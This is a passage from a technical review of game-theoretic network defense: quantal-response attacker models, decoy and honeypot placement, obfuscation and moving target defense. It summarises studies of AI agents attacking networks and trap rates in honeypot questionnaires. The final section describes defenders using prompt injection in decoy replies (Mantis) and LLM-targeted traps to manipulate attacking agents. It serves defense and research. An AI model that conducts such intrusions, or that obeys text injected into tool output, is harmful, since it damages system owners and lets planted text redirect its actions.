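| λ | Database | Mail server | Test machine | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
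| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 3.70 |
| Infinite | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.56 |

When the firm plans well, a moderately unreliable attacker does the most damage. A random attacker wastes effort, and a perfect one can be steered toward the system the firm least minds losing. An attacker in between is good enough to find valuable systems but too erratic to steer. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern on a network of eight machines, where the defender did worst at about λ = 0.5.

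They also proved in general that, as λ grows, the value of the best quantal plan approaches the value of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, while the value of the equilibrium plan itself approaches the average over all the tied systems. This average is normally lower than the equilibrium value because the optimal plan creates ties on purpose.

The calculation is no longer a linear program, and it can have several local optima, which are plans that no small change improves but that are not the best overall. Rahman and colleagues ran a standard optimizer from 50 random starting plans and kept the best result. On 16 machines this took less than a second, and the starting plans almost always led to the same result.

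### Tests on networks with real vulnerabilities

Rahman and colleagues compared the two kinds of plan on a network of eight systems and on a 16-system version with backup copies. Each system has a real, published flaw. Five are in computer software, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, and Ripple20, a family of flaws in the networking code of small connected devices. The other three are in physical equipment: an industrial controller, a home sensor hub and an endoscope camera. The defender chooses the probability of placing a decoy on each system, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, picks one target. The defender gains when the target is a decoy and loses a larger amount when it isn't. All the scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

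Valuing the flaws under two versions of the standard severity scores gave four games in all. In each game, the defender planned for one of six values of λ between 0.5 and 50, and the attacker's true λ was one of the same six. The quantal plan beat the equilibrium plan in all 144 combinations, 36 per game.

In the 16-system game with the newer scores, the defender's expected payoff under the equilibrium plan was -76.92, but it fell to between -77.41 and -77.45 against quantal attackers. The plan made five systems (three copies of the Log4Shell server and two Ripple20 gateways) equally attractive to the attacker, and the -76.92 figure assumed an attack on the one where the defender would lose least. The quantal plan covered the same five systems with nearly the same probabilities and did better by 0.03 to 0.49 points, or 0.19 on average.

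The older severity scores produced a much larger gap. They give more systems similar values, and the equilibrium plan tied nine of them. The plan's predicted payoff was -63.1, but its actual payoff was about -80 because the defender loses between 85.5 and 91.7 on some of the tied systems. A quantal plan built for λ = 2 had a payoff of -65.5 against an attacker with that λ. The loss from ties therefore depends on how much the tied systems differ in value to the defender, who can check this before adopting a plan.

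The paper's headline advantage of 46 to 175 percent comes from a separate set of 25 variations on the 16-system game, with different rewards, penalties and costs. It is the improvement in the average score as a percentage of the equilibrium plan's score. One variation uses the main game's capture reward of 5, and the paper's trend implies a gain of more than 77 percent for it. In the main game, the gain is 0.19 points on about 77, or about 0.25 percent. The paper notes that the 25 variations rescale their payoffs, which may account for some of the difference. These percentages mean little anyway, because adding a constant to every payoff changes them without changing any decision. The gains in points are more reliable, and range from almost nothing to about 15, depending on the ties.

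Placing decoys at random scored -97.75 in the main game, and putting them all on the most valuable system scored -107. A sensible plan gains about 20 points over random placement, with or without the correction for imperfect attackers, and the correction usually adds a fraction of a point. The same five systems mattered most under both methods.

Rahman and colleagues also fixed the plan for λ = 2 and ran it against 18 attackers, many of which don't follow the quantal formula. The plan beat the equilibrium plan against 12 of them, including attackers with a differently shaped error and attackers who break near-ties in the way that hurts the defender most. It effectively tied with the equilibrium plan against two and did worse against four, by between 0.12 and 0.24 points. Three of those four usually take the single best target but sometimes pick at random. The fourth ignores the defender's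 plan and assumes that decoys are spread evenly. An AI agent that moves too quickly to study the defenses could behave like this fourth attacker, though the loss is small.

The range of λ in these tests is narrower than it looks. The attacker's payoffs in the main game span roughly 150 points. At λ = 0.5, the lowest value in the 144 comparisons, the attacker is about 150 times less likely to choose a target that is 10 points worse. The comparisons therefore show that the method handles near-ties, but they give little evidence about attackers who make large mistakes.

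### Estimating λ from observed choices

A defender with records of past attacks can estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the attacker chose system *i* on *n*ᵢ occasions, the quantity to maximize is

ln L(λ) = Σᵢ nᵢ ln qᵢ(λ)

For this formula, the best λ is the one at which the attacker's predicted average payoff equals the average payoff of the choices the attacker actually made.

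Suppose the firm covers each system a third of the time and records 100 attempts, with 60 on the database, 25 on the mail server and 15 on the test machine. The average payoff of these choices is 0.60 × 6 + 0.25 × 3.33 + 0.15 × 2 = 4.73, and the formula gives the same average when λ = 0.34. The margin of error for λ is about 0.12. With only 20 attempts it would be about 0.27, too wide to rule out an attacker who is close to random.

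These margins assume that the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts by one attacker's agents may amount to far fewer independent choices, so the defender should calculate the margin by resampling whole campaigns. The estimate of λ also depends on the assumed payoffs. If the attacker has a good reason, unknown to the firm, to prefer the mail server, the preference will look like carelessness and the estimate will be too low.

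A value of λ must also be converted before it is used in another game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) point out in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that multiplying all payoffs by a factor divides the fitted λ by the same factor. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates for people of between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The firm's payoffs run from -2 to 10, a span of 12, so the same people would have a λ of about 0.3 to 1.3 in the firm's game, and about 0.03 to 0.1 on the 150-point scale of the main test above. Rahman and colleagues recommend a default of 5 for the 150-point scale, which describes an attacker far more precise than a person.

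### Whether the formula fits AI agents

Some evidence suggests that quantal response describes how language models choose. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) gave a language model 400 versions of a task in which it had to infer from a ball's color which of two boxes the ball came from. The model's choices followed the quantal response curve and became more random at higher temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance goes into its output.

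Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted λ for four freely downloadable models on all 144 basic types of two-player, two-choice game, with payoffs from 1 to 4. Three of the models had a λ between 1.89 and 2.04, compared with 0.91 for people playing the same games. Converted to the firm's payoffs, the three models' λ values are about 0.5.

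The fourth model, GPT-OSS, reasons at length before answering. Its λ was only 0.87, yet it made the choice recommended by game theory more consistently than the others did. The fit assumes that a player expects its opponent to choose at random, but GPT-OSS behaved as though it expected a more thoughtful opponent. It therefore often passed up the option that would be best against a random opponent, which lowered its λ. A defender who took the low λ as a sign of confusion would badly underestimate such an attacker.

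These models always gave their single most likely answer, so the same question produced the same choice every time. The fitted λ therefore describes only how their choices varied from one game to the next. If an AI agent errs in this way, it will repeat its error at every network that looks the same to it, whereas the formula assumes a new random draw each time.

Other work also finds errors that look more systematic than random. Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ for five models in a bluffing game and got values from 0.53 to 1.11, but a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well as quantal response did. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under one description of the game and about 65 percent under two others, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59 percent under all three. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to withdraw some of their original estimates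 because two models had often run out of space and returned empty answers, which the software silently recorded as moves. A defender's logs could contain the same error if they record a stalled agent as having made a choice.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models in 12 games that people had played in earlier experiments. They fitted quantal response separately to each pairing of players and measured the mismatch between predicted and observed play, where 0 is a perfect fit. The average mismatch was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for the models. In these games, each player also has to guess what the other will do. An attacker who has seen the defender's plan doesn't, so quantal response may fit better in a security game.

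Different models may also make similar errors. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models from different developers on a game in which raising a player's own payoff should, in equilibrium, leave that player's choices unchanged. All six shifted toward the option whose payoff was raised, by similar estimated amounts, between 0.33 and 0.36. Quantal response predicts a shift in this direction, but the formula does not require separate attackers to err by the same amount.

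Two studies of hacking itself suggest that an AI agent can have fixed habits and still behave unpredictably from one run to the next. *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found that each agent concentrated on a few kinds of attack, whatever its instructions. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable honeypot with the same instructions. Each model fully broke in on between 25 and 85 of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini alone used 98 different strategies.

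None of these studies measured how AI agents choose among several systems in a defended network, which is what a defender needs to know. The AI models tested are also older or smaller than the best ones on sale now, although attackers favor cheap models. For planning, λ = 0.5 on the firm's scale is a reasonable guess for a simple agent but a poor one for an agent that reasons at length.

The formula also treats every system as a separate option, so it predicts that three identical servers will attract three times as many attacks as one. An agent that recognizes the servers as copies might treat them as a single option, so a defender who relies on the formula could overestimate how many attacks a batch of identical decoys will draw away.

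### Plans that depend less on λ

One response to this uncertainty is to plan for a range of λ values. Rahman and colleagues tried two such plans on the main game, one that did best on average over their six values of λ and one that did best against the worst of the six. Both averaged -77.22, compared with -77.25 for the plan built for λ = 2 and -77.44 for the equilibrium plan. When the plausible range of λ is no wider than this, averaging over it adds almost nothing compared with planning for a single value.

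MATCH, a method that James Pita and colleagues published in 2012, does not use λ. It limits how much more the defender can lose when the attacker deviates from the best reply, in proportion to how much the attacker loses by deviating. If the defender's extra loss can be no larger than the attacker's loss, the firm's best plan has coverages of 0.58, 0.34 and 0.08. A perfect attacker goes for the test machine, and the firm loses 3.69. An attacker who goes for the database by mistake gets 0.50 less, and the firm loses 0.50 more. Rahman and colleagues note that MATCH can beat quantal methods when the defender has the wrong λ.

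The most cautious plan does not depend on the attacker's reasoning and makes the firm's expected loss the same on every system. For the firm, this is the same as the earlier plan for an attacker who loses nothing when caught, and the expected loss is 3.87 whatever the attacker does.

| Plan | Perfect attacker, ties in the firm's favor | Quantal attacker, λ = 0.5 | Worst possible choice of target |
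|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 3.56 | 4.00 | 4.44 |
| MATCH, one for one | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.19 |
| Quantal plan for λ = 0.5 | 3.92 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Equal losses | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

The equal-loss plan adds almost nothing to the firm's losses against the quantal attacker and does not require knowing λ, so it is a good starting point for this firm. It works well here because the firm and the attacker rank the systems in the same order. If the firm had an archive that it valued highly but no attacker wanted, the plan would waste monitoring on it, and a method that accounts for the attacker's payoffs would do much better.

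With more data, a defender can drop the formula and model the attacker's actual habits. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a framework in which the player who moves first starts with a family of possible response models, picks the one closest to the other side's observed behavior, and plans against that. Zhu illustrates it with deceptive emails and doesn't test it on network defense. A simple version would add a term to the quantal formula for each kind of system, so that an agent's standing preference for, say, mail servers counts separately from its response to payoffs. Because many attackers use publicly available models, a defender can estimate these preferences before an attack by running the same models against an isolated copy of the network and recording where they go.

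## Placing decoys to deter, divert or detect

A defender can plant decoys to deter, divert or detect intruders. Decoys deter an intruder that gives up because too many of the targets may be fake. They divert an intruder that spends an attempt on a decoy instead of a real system, and they detect an intruder that touches one. Each purpose calls for a different number of decoys in different places, and AI attackers that are cheap to run weaken some of these uses much more than others.

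### How many decoys deter an intruder

Suppose a network has *r* real machines, each worth *V* to an intruder, and *d* decoys that look the same from outside. Every attempt costs the intruder *c*, and touching a decoy costs a further *L*, because the defenders then throw the intruder out. An attempt on a machine chosen at random has an expected payoff of

[r/(r + d)]V − [d/(r + d)]L − c

The attack stops paying when this reaches zero. Multiplying through by *r* + *d* gives *rV* − *dL* − *c*(*r* + *d*) = 0, and solving for *d* gives the number of decoys the defender needs:

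d = r(V − c) / (L + c)

The number of decoys needed to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker loses by trying. In a network with 10 real machines, each worth 100 to an attacker who cannot tell them from decoys, a human team that loses 20 on every attempt and another 50 when it hits a decoy breaks even at 10 × 80 / 70 = 11.4 decoys, so 12 are enough to deter it. An AI agent that loses 1 on every attempt and another 5 when it hits a decoy breaks even only at 10 × 99 / 6 = 165 decoys.

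By the same calculation, a machine is worth attacking to an intruder only if the chance that it is fake is below (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *L*).

| Intruder | Cost per attempt | Loss if caught | Decoys needed | Highest chance of a fake worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 20 | 50 | 12 | 53% |
| AI agent | 1 | 5 | 165 | 94% |
| AI agent with more to lose | 1 | 50 | 20 | 66% |

In the last row, the defenders respond to a touched decoy by closing all of the intruder's access routes, so the agent loses as much as the human team. That cuts the number of decoys needed for deterrence from 165 to 20, so a harsher response to an alarm can deter more than many extra decoys. But such a loss is hard to impose on an attacker who has 1,200 other targets and can return the next day for about $4.

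The formula also covers an intruder who tries every machine, because the total payoff of a full sweep, *rV* − *dL* − *c*(*r* + *d*), reaches zero at the same point. But the formula understates the decoys needed against an intruder who survives each mistake and can stop at any time. If there is one real machine and the intruder stops after finding it, the search hits only half the decoys on average, so deterrence takes twice as many as the formula gives.

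### How valuable a decoy should look

Diversion only requires the intruder to choose the wrong target. The defender then has to decide which real system each decoy should resemble.

The firm's database, mail server and test machine are again worth 10, 6 and 4. Suppose the intruder knows what the firm owns and has one attempt, and that attacking a decoy only wastes that attempt. With one decoy copy of the database, an attempt on a database is worth 5 on average, because half of the databases are fake. With two decoy copies, it is worth 3.33.

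| Decoys | Best placement | Intruder's best target | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Database | 10 |
| 1 | Database copy | Mail server | 6 |
| 2 | Add a mail server copy | Database | 5 |
| 3 | Add a second database copy | Test machine | 4 |
| 4 | Add a test machine copy | Database | 3.33 |

Each new decoy should copy the target that the intruder currently most wants to attack. This evens out the intruder's payoffs across targets, as ORIGAMI does with monitoring, except that decoys can only be added in whole units.

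The defender has more options when the intruder doesn't know what the firm owns, because a decoy can also pass for a system that the firm never had. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) models this as the honeypot selection game. Chance first draws the values of the real servers. The defender sees them and chooses the value that each of a fixed number of honeypots will imitate. The intruder sees all the values in no particular order, knows how many are fake and how common each kind of server is, and attacks one. The intruder gains the server's value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot.

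One example has two real servers, worth 4 and 3, and one honeypot. Making the honeypot look like a server worth 5 fools a naive intruder, but a more careful one may decide that it is too good to be true and attack the server worth 4.

In the smallest version of the game, a honeypot that always looks the same protects the firm less than one that matches the real server. Suppose there is one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and one honeypot. Without the honeypot, the firm loses 1.5 on average. If the honeypot always appears to be worth 2, an intruder who sees a 1 and a 2 knows that the 1 is real, and the firm's average loss is 1. If it always appears to be worth 1, the average loss is 1.25. If it always matches the real server, the intruder has to guess, and the average loss is 0.75, which no other plan can improve on.

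When there are fewer honeypots than servers, the defender can't match every server and has to randomize. Píbil and colleagues solved the game for five real servers worth between 1 and 4 and up to five honeypots. Always imitating the most valuable kind of server gained almost nothing after the first honeypot, and choosing honeypot values at random helped only a little. The equilibrium plan did clearly better than both and kept improving as they added honeypots. Its mix of values stayed fairly stable as the number of honeypots grew, with somewhat more weight on the lower values.

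The plan almost never used honeypots worth 1. Suppose four servers look to be worth 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the intruder knows that there is one honeypot somewhere. By attacking one of the four at random, the intruder gets at least 2.5 on average, even if one of the 4s is fake. The intruder will therefore never attack a machine worth 1, and a honeypot that appears to have that value is wasted.

In a second version, the intruder can test servers three times before attacking, and each test correctly identifies a real server 90 percent of the time and a honeypot 70 percent of the time. The best plans then made honeypots look like the most valuable servers more often. The linear program for either version grows exponentially with the number of servers, so defenders of large networks have to rely on the general rule that decoys should imitate a mix of the systems intruders want, rather than all imitating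 the most attractive one.

Like the basic security game, this game allows the intruder only one attack. But an agent that tries every machine will eventually reach the real ones, however well the defender chooses the decoys, unless something stops it first.

### How many decoys detect an intruder

If any touch on a decoy raises an alarm, an intruder who touches *k* machines at random escapes notice only if all of them are real. The chance of an alarm is therefore

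1 − C(r, k) / C(r + d, k)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. With 10 real machines and 10 decoys, an intruder who touches 3 has 1,140 possible choices, of which 120 contain no decoy. The chance of an alarm is 89.5 percent. On average, the intruder touches *r*/(*d* + 1) real machines before the first decoy.

| Decoys among 10 real machines | Chance of an alarm after 3 touches | Real machines touched before the first alarm |
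|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 73.6% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 89.5% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 97.0% | 0.5 |

Ten decoys are far too few to deter the AI agent, but they are enough to catch it most of the time. When the goal is detection, the agent's ability to make many attempts with little effort helps the defender, because touching 6 machines instead of 3 raises the chance of an alarm to 99.5 percent.

An intruder who triggers an alarm can continue until the defenders react. With 10 decoys, each further attempt lands on a real machine about half the time, so four more attempts raise the expected number of real machines touched from 0.9 to 2.9.

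### Tests with human attackers

In the Tularosa study, 139 professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. The organizers added 50 decoys to some of the copies and told some participants that there might be deception on the network. They used all four combinations so that they could separate the effect of the decoys from that of the warning. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the results for 123 of the participants.

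Participants reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits with neither decoys nor a warning, 4.8 with only a warning, 2.3 with only decoys and 1.9 with both. The difference between networks with and without decoys was statistically significant, but the effect of a warning alone was not. The decoys also drew effort away from real machines, at which participants aimed an average of 23 commands when decoys were present and 32 when they weren't.

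Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The setup made this likely, because half the machines were decoys and a single packet triggered an alarm. An intruder choosing machines at random in such a network touches only one real machine, on average, before the first decoy.

Warned participants set off their first alarm after 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others, apparently because some of them went looking for the deception. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned participants. If a defender admits to using decoys, attackers may therefore engage less deeply with them but still set off the alarm. The participants were people who had one day to work on a simulated network and nothing to lose if caught, and most of them said that such jobs normally take a week or more.

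In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire to show 47 people, mostly security professionals, snapshots of what an intruder sees, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. The participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as traps. Of the 174 snapshots, 71 contained decoys, 23 contained real weaknesses and 80 contained neither.

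People attacked the decoy in 37 percent of their answers and recognized it as a trap in 15 percent. When Kahlhofer and colleagues added a decoy to a snapshot that already had a real weakness, 22 percent fewer people marked the weakness. This is the best direct evidence that decoys divert human attention, although the study tested only five kinds of decoy and only two had a significant effect on their own. Moderately noticeable decoys worked best, since people often saw through the obvious ones and overlooked the well-hidden ones.

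### Recognizing a trap and attacking it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarizes *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which Prinos, Brush and Denton gave the same questionnaire to 21 language models from 10 providers.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the decoy (trap rate) | 37% | 78.5% |
| Found the real weakness | 44% | 77.6% |
| Effect of a decoy on attacks on real weaknesses | 22% fewer | No significant change |

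The models' trap rates ranged from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 percent for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all above the human average. Unlike people, the models were especially likely to go for the most obvious bait. They were also better than people at finding real weaknesses, and the decoys didn't noticeably distract them.

When a model recognized a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73 percent of the time and avoided it 20 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 98 percent of the traps and attacked 73 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick recognized 10 percent and attacked 68 percent. Across the 21 models, how often a model recognized traps barely predicted how often it avoided them.

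This could be sound reasoning. An intruder who loses 1 per attempt and 5 when caught should attack any machine that is less than 94 percent likely to be fake, and in a questionnaire an attack has no penalty. An agent with a reason to avoid alarms might act on its suspicions more often. The scoring may also explain part of the result. An answer counts as an attack on the decoy if any mark falls on it, so a model that marks more lines will hit more decoys and find more real weaknesses. People almost never marked every line, but the white paper doesn't report how many lines the models marked.

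Horizon3.ai sells security products and has an interest in the results. The test was also a questionnaire, not a live attack. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single turn, from one fixed prompt and without tools or memory, and that the questions covered only reconnaissance. The figures show which lines a model picks out as worth attacking, but an agent may act differently over an hour inside a network.

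The trap rates still give a rough idea of how much detection depends on the intruder's judgment. An intruder that comes across 3 of the 20 machines has an 89.5 percent chance of raising an alarm if it acts on every decoy it finds. That chance falls to 46 percent at the human trap rate of 37 percent, but only to 79 percent at the models' rate.

### Live tests with AI agents

The live tests support the finding on detection. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports 951 runs in which ten models attacked a real cloud environment containing decoys. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. In 95.9 percent of the runs that got that far, a decoy alarm came first, a median of 8 minutes before the first critical action. Tracebit sells decoys and has called AI attackers an "existential threat" to companies like itself, so its results need independent confirmation. But the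 company's founder, Cox (2026), is cautious about them in *Context bombs*, calling the eight minutes "an uncomfortably short window" in which to notice and contain an attack.

Tracebit also found that telling an agent it might face deception made the worst outcomes less likely, but naming a trap made little difference in the questionnaire. hrbrmstr suggests that announcing decoys could therefore be a useful defense. Cox is less hopeful because defenders do not write the instructions that attackers give their agents.

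The evidence on diversion is more mixed. *AgentLSD* (2026) tested three models on hacking challenges with planted decoys, and the models touched a decoy in 39 to 57 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V4 did so most often, but it solved 87 percent of the challenges when it touched a decoy and 85 percent when it didn't. The corresponding rates were 70 and 92 percent for Gemma-4 31B, and 28 and 65 percent for GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 120B did so much worse after touching a decoy because it kept working on it for a median of about 14 steps, while the others moved on after about four. Some of these gaps may exist because agents that are already stuck are more likely to touch a decoy. Still, diversion depends on how quickly an agent leaves a decoy, and touching one does not show that the agent believes it is real.

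A later experiment, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), is the strongest evidence that diversion can still work. Seven AI models attacked a cloud environment that contained ordinary decoys, and reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. After Tracebit added nine kinds of lure designed for AI agents, such as false documents and slow, pointless tasks, the models succeeded in only 13 of 70 runs, and the average model cost per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

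One of the lures was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With that report alone, four of the models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. The report deters an agent by persuading it that the real machines are probably fake, which takes much less work than building 165 decoys. The lures did much less against the strongest attacker, OpenAI's Astra, which still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine lures together, although it took about nine times as long. Tracebit reports that more capable models were harder to deceive, so these gains may not last.

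### Where decoy placement goes wrong

Detection is the most reliable use of decoys against attackers that cost little to run. Deterrence through cost fails because these attackers have so little to lose, and ordinary diversion fails because they have the resources to try both the decoy and the real system. An agent that keeps attacking and tries both touches more machines, which makes it easier to detect.

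A defender can waste decoys by putting them beside the intruder's route instead of on it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a small AI agent against a test service that leaked a real access key. In the two runs with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the key and copied the protected records. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a fake key in the same place. In 19 of 20 sessions, the agent used the fake key and the service cut it off.

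In the same experiment, adding a decoy prevented no more thefts than fixing the underlying weakness alone. A small model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the key leaked. It stole them in none of the 20 sessions when Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in none when a fake key replaced the real one. The decoy did identify the intruder, which closing the leak could not do. Ghifiardi used two small models and one mock service, and told the agent in these sessions where to look, so a stronger agent might not fall for the decoy as reliably.

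Decoys can also catch legitimate AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found, and lost its access. As companies give more routine work to AI agents, contact with a decoy becomes weaker evidence of an intruder. Defenders should keep decoys off the routes their own agents use, and their automatic response should be easy to reverse, like the 15-minute suspension in Ghifiardi's system.

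The worst mistake is to plant decoys and leave their alarms for someone to read later. The 70 successful runs in Tracebit's later experiment took place on a network with ordinary decoys, and nobody intervened. Ghifiardi linked a honeypot's alarm directly to the service's access controls, and the service refused the intruder's next request within about a third of a second of the login attempt that triggered the alarm. A second, legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

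Shutting an intruder out at once reveals which machine was the decoy, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attackers can train their agents to recognize decoys. The defender can instead keep the intruder connected and divert it somewhere harmless. Roh and colleagues eliminated nearly all real compromise by combining decoys with a router that moved detected intruders to a shadow copy of the service.

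## Hiding real systems and redirecting intruders

A defender can set up decoys that look valuable, or use obfuscation to make a valuable system look unimportant. The defender controls how each machine responds to an intruder's scans for details such as its operating system and services, and can make some of the responses false.

### Choosing what each system appears to be

Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, modeled this choice as a cyber deception game. Every machine has a true configuration, which determines its value to an intruder, and an appearance, which is all that a scan reveals. The defender gives each machine an appearance. The intruder then picks an appearance and attacks a machine that has it, at random if there are several. The expected payoff from appearance *a* is the average value of the machines behind it:

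U(a) = (total value of the machines that show a) / (number of machines that show a)

The defender wants to make the largest of these averages as small as possible. Unlike in the monitoring game, the defender cannot randomize, because administrators rarely change a network's configuration and the intruder can study one fixed view of it.

Suppose the firm has no monitoring and the intruder has one attempt. The firm's database, mail server and test machine are again worth 10, 6 and 4 to both sides. An informed intruder knows the firm's plan but cannot tell apart machines that look the same. A naive intruder believes the scan results and attacks whichever machine looks most valuable.

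| Disguise | Loss to an informed intruder | Loss to a naive intruder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Database looks like a mail server | 8 | 8 |
| Database looks like a test machine | 7 | 6 |
| All three look like test machines | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Database and test machine swap appearances | 10 | 4 |

If the database looks like a test machine, the two apparent test machines are worth 7 on average, slightly more than the mail server. An informed intruder attacks one of them, while a naive intruder attacks the mail server. The swap works best against a naive intruder, who attacks the test machine, but it does nothing against an informed one because each machine still looks different from the others.

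The firm cannot reduce its expected loss below 6.67 against an informed intruder. That is the average value of the three machines, and however the firm groups them, some group must have an average at least that high. Making all the machines look the same reaches this limit, so it is the best plan when possible.

If the chance that the intruder is informed is *p*, the firm expects to lose 4 + 6*p* with the swap, 6 + *p* with the disguised database and 6.67 with identical machines. The swap is best when *p* is below 40 percent, the disguised database when it is between 40 and 67 percent, and identical machines when it is above 67 percent. Schlenker and colleagues found the same trade-off in randomly generated networks. Plans for naive intruders did much worse when the intruder was informed, and plans for informed intruders missed most of the possible gain against naive ones.

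A machine's possible disguises are limited because they must not interfere with the services its users need. In one example from the paper, three machines are worth 10, 6 and 0, and only the worthless one can pass for either of the others. If it is disguised as the machine worth 10, an attack on one of those two yields 5 on average, so the intruder attacks the machine worth 6 instead. If it is disguised as the machine worth 6, the intruder can identify the machine worth 10 and attack it.

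Schlenker and colleagues proved that finding the best plan under such limits is NP-hard. They also gave a fast approximation. It goes through the machines in random order, gives each the appearance that keeps the intruder's best payoff lowest, and repeats this for 1,000 orders. With 15 machines it finished in under a second, and the intruder's payoff was at most 3.4 percent above what the best plan would allow.

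*General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) points out that making all machines look alike can be a mistake when the intruder and the defender value them differently. Researchers call this version of the problem a camouflage game. Suppose the mail server is worth 8 to the intruder, who can send scams from it, but the firm loses only 2 if it is taken. If all three machines look alike, the firm expects to lose (10 + 2 + 4)/3 = 5.33. If only the database is disguised as a test machine, those two are worth 7 on average to the intruder, who therefore takes the mail server, and the firm loses 2. The firm should make sure the intruder prefers the intended target by a clear margin, because with a fixed plan it cannot adjust a probability slightly to break a tie. Thakoor and colleagues therefore assume that ties go against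 the defender.

### Intruders who try everything

If every attack works, an intruder who attacks all three machines gets 20 whatever they look like. But an attack usually depends on the software the machine really runs, so one prepared for a test machine may fail on a disguised database. *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, by Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues, adds this to the model. The intruder now chooses both a machine and a method, and the attack succeeds only if they match. When the firm's three machines look alike, an intruder with one attempt does best by trying a database attack on one of them, which succeeds a third of the time. The firm's expected loss is 3.33, half the loss when every attack worked.

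An AI agent can try an attack on every machine with little effort, but the defenders may notice each failure. Suppose a network has 50 machines that look the same, one of which is a database. An intruder trying a database attack on them in random order fails 24.5 times on average before reaching the database. If the defenders notice one failed attempt in ten, they detect the intruder first about 80 percent of the time. If the intruder could tell which machine was the database, it would succeed on the first attempt. Against attackers that can retry with little effort, obfuscation helps mostly by producing more evidence for monitoring, and it achieves little without monitoring.

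### Changing addresses and configurations

A defender can also keep changing the network's addresses or software so that what an intruder learns goes out of date. Security researchers call this moving target defense. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the field, counts 28 studies of it. In many of these studies, the intruder knows how often the defender uses each configuration but not which one is currently in use.

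Changing addresses at random does little against scanning itself. An intruder who checks each of a network's 256 possible addresses once will find every machine if the addresses are fixed. If the defender shuffles all the addresses after every check, the intruder still has a 63 percent chance of finding any given machine in 256 checks. The defender does better by predicting the scan. *LLM* (2026), named for a look-ahead method rather than a language model, simulates eight machines on such a network and moves them according to the intruder's past scans. The intruder hit fewer of the machines' addresses than on a static network. Against random scans, which can't be predicted, the method was only about as good as an older one.

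Frequent changes help more after the scan, when the intruder is preparing an attack. If a server moves every hour and an intruder who finds it at a random moment needs 50 minutes to finish the attack, the attack succeeds only one time in six. An AI agent that needs five minutes succeeds 11 times in 12. To cut the agent's success rate to one in six, the server would have to move every six minutes, which would cause ten times as much disruption.

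*Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) models the defense as a Stackelberg game in which the cost of a switch depends on both the old and the new configuration, and some configurations take longer to attack than others. The defender therefore has to choose both the next configuration and how long to keep the current one. *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (2019) cautiously assumes that the intruder always learns the configuration by the end of each period, which is sensible for AI agents because they can scan again after every change.

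### Traps built for AI agents

Because an AI agent decides its next step from what it reads, a defender can influence it by changing what the network returns. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, Mantis, which runs decoy services with deliberate weaknesses. When an agent exploits one, the reply contains prompt injection, text written so that a language model will treat it as instructions. Sending the injection only after an exploit protects honest visitors. Pasquini and colleagues also found agents easier to manipulate once they had made some progress.

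*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for hiding real systems, planting honeytokens aimed at language models and trapping agents in pointless loops. Most do not rely on prompt injection. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in tests, and a free tool inserts them automatically.
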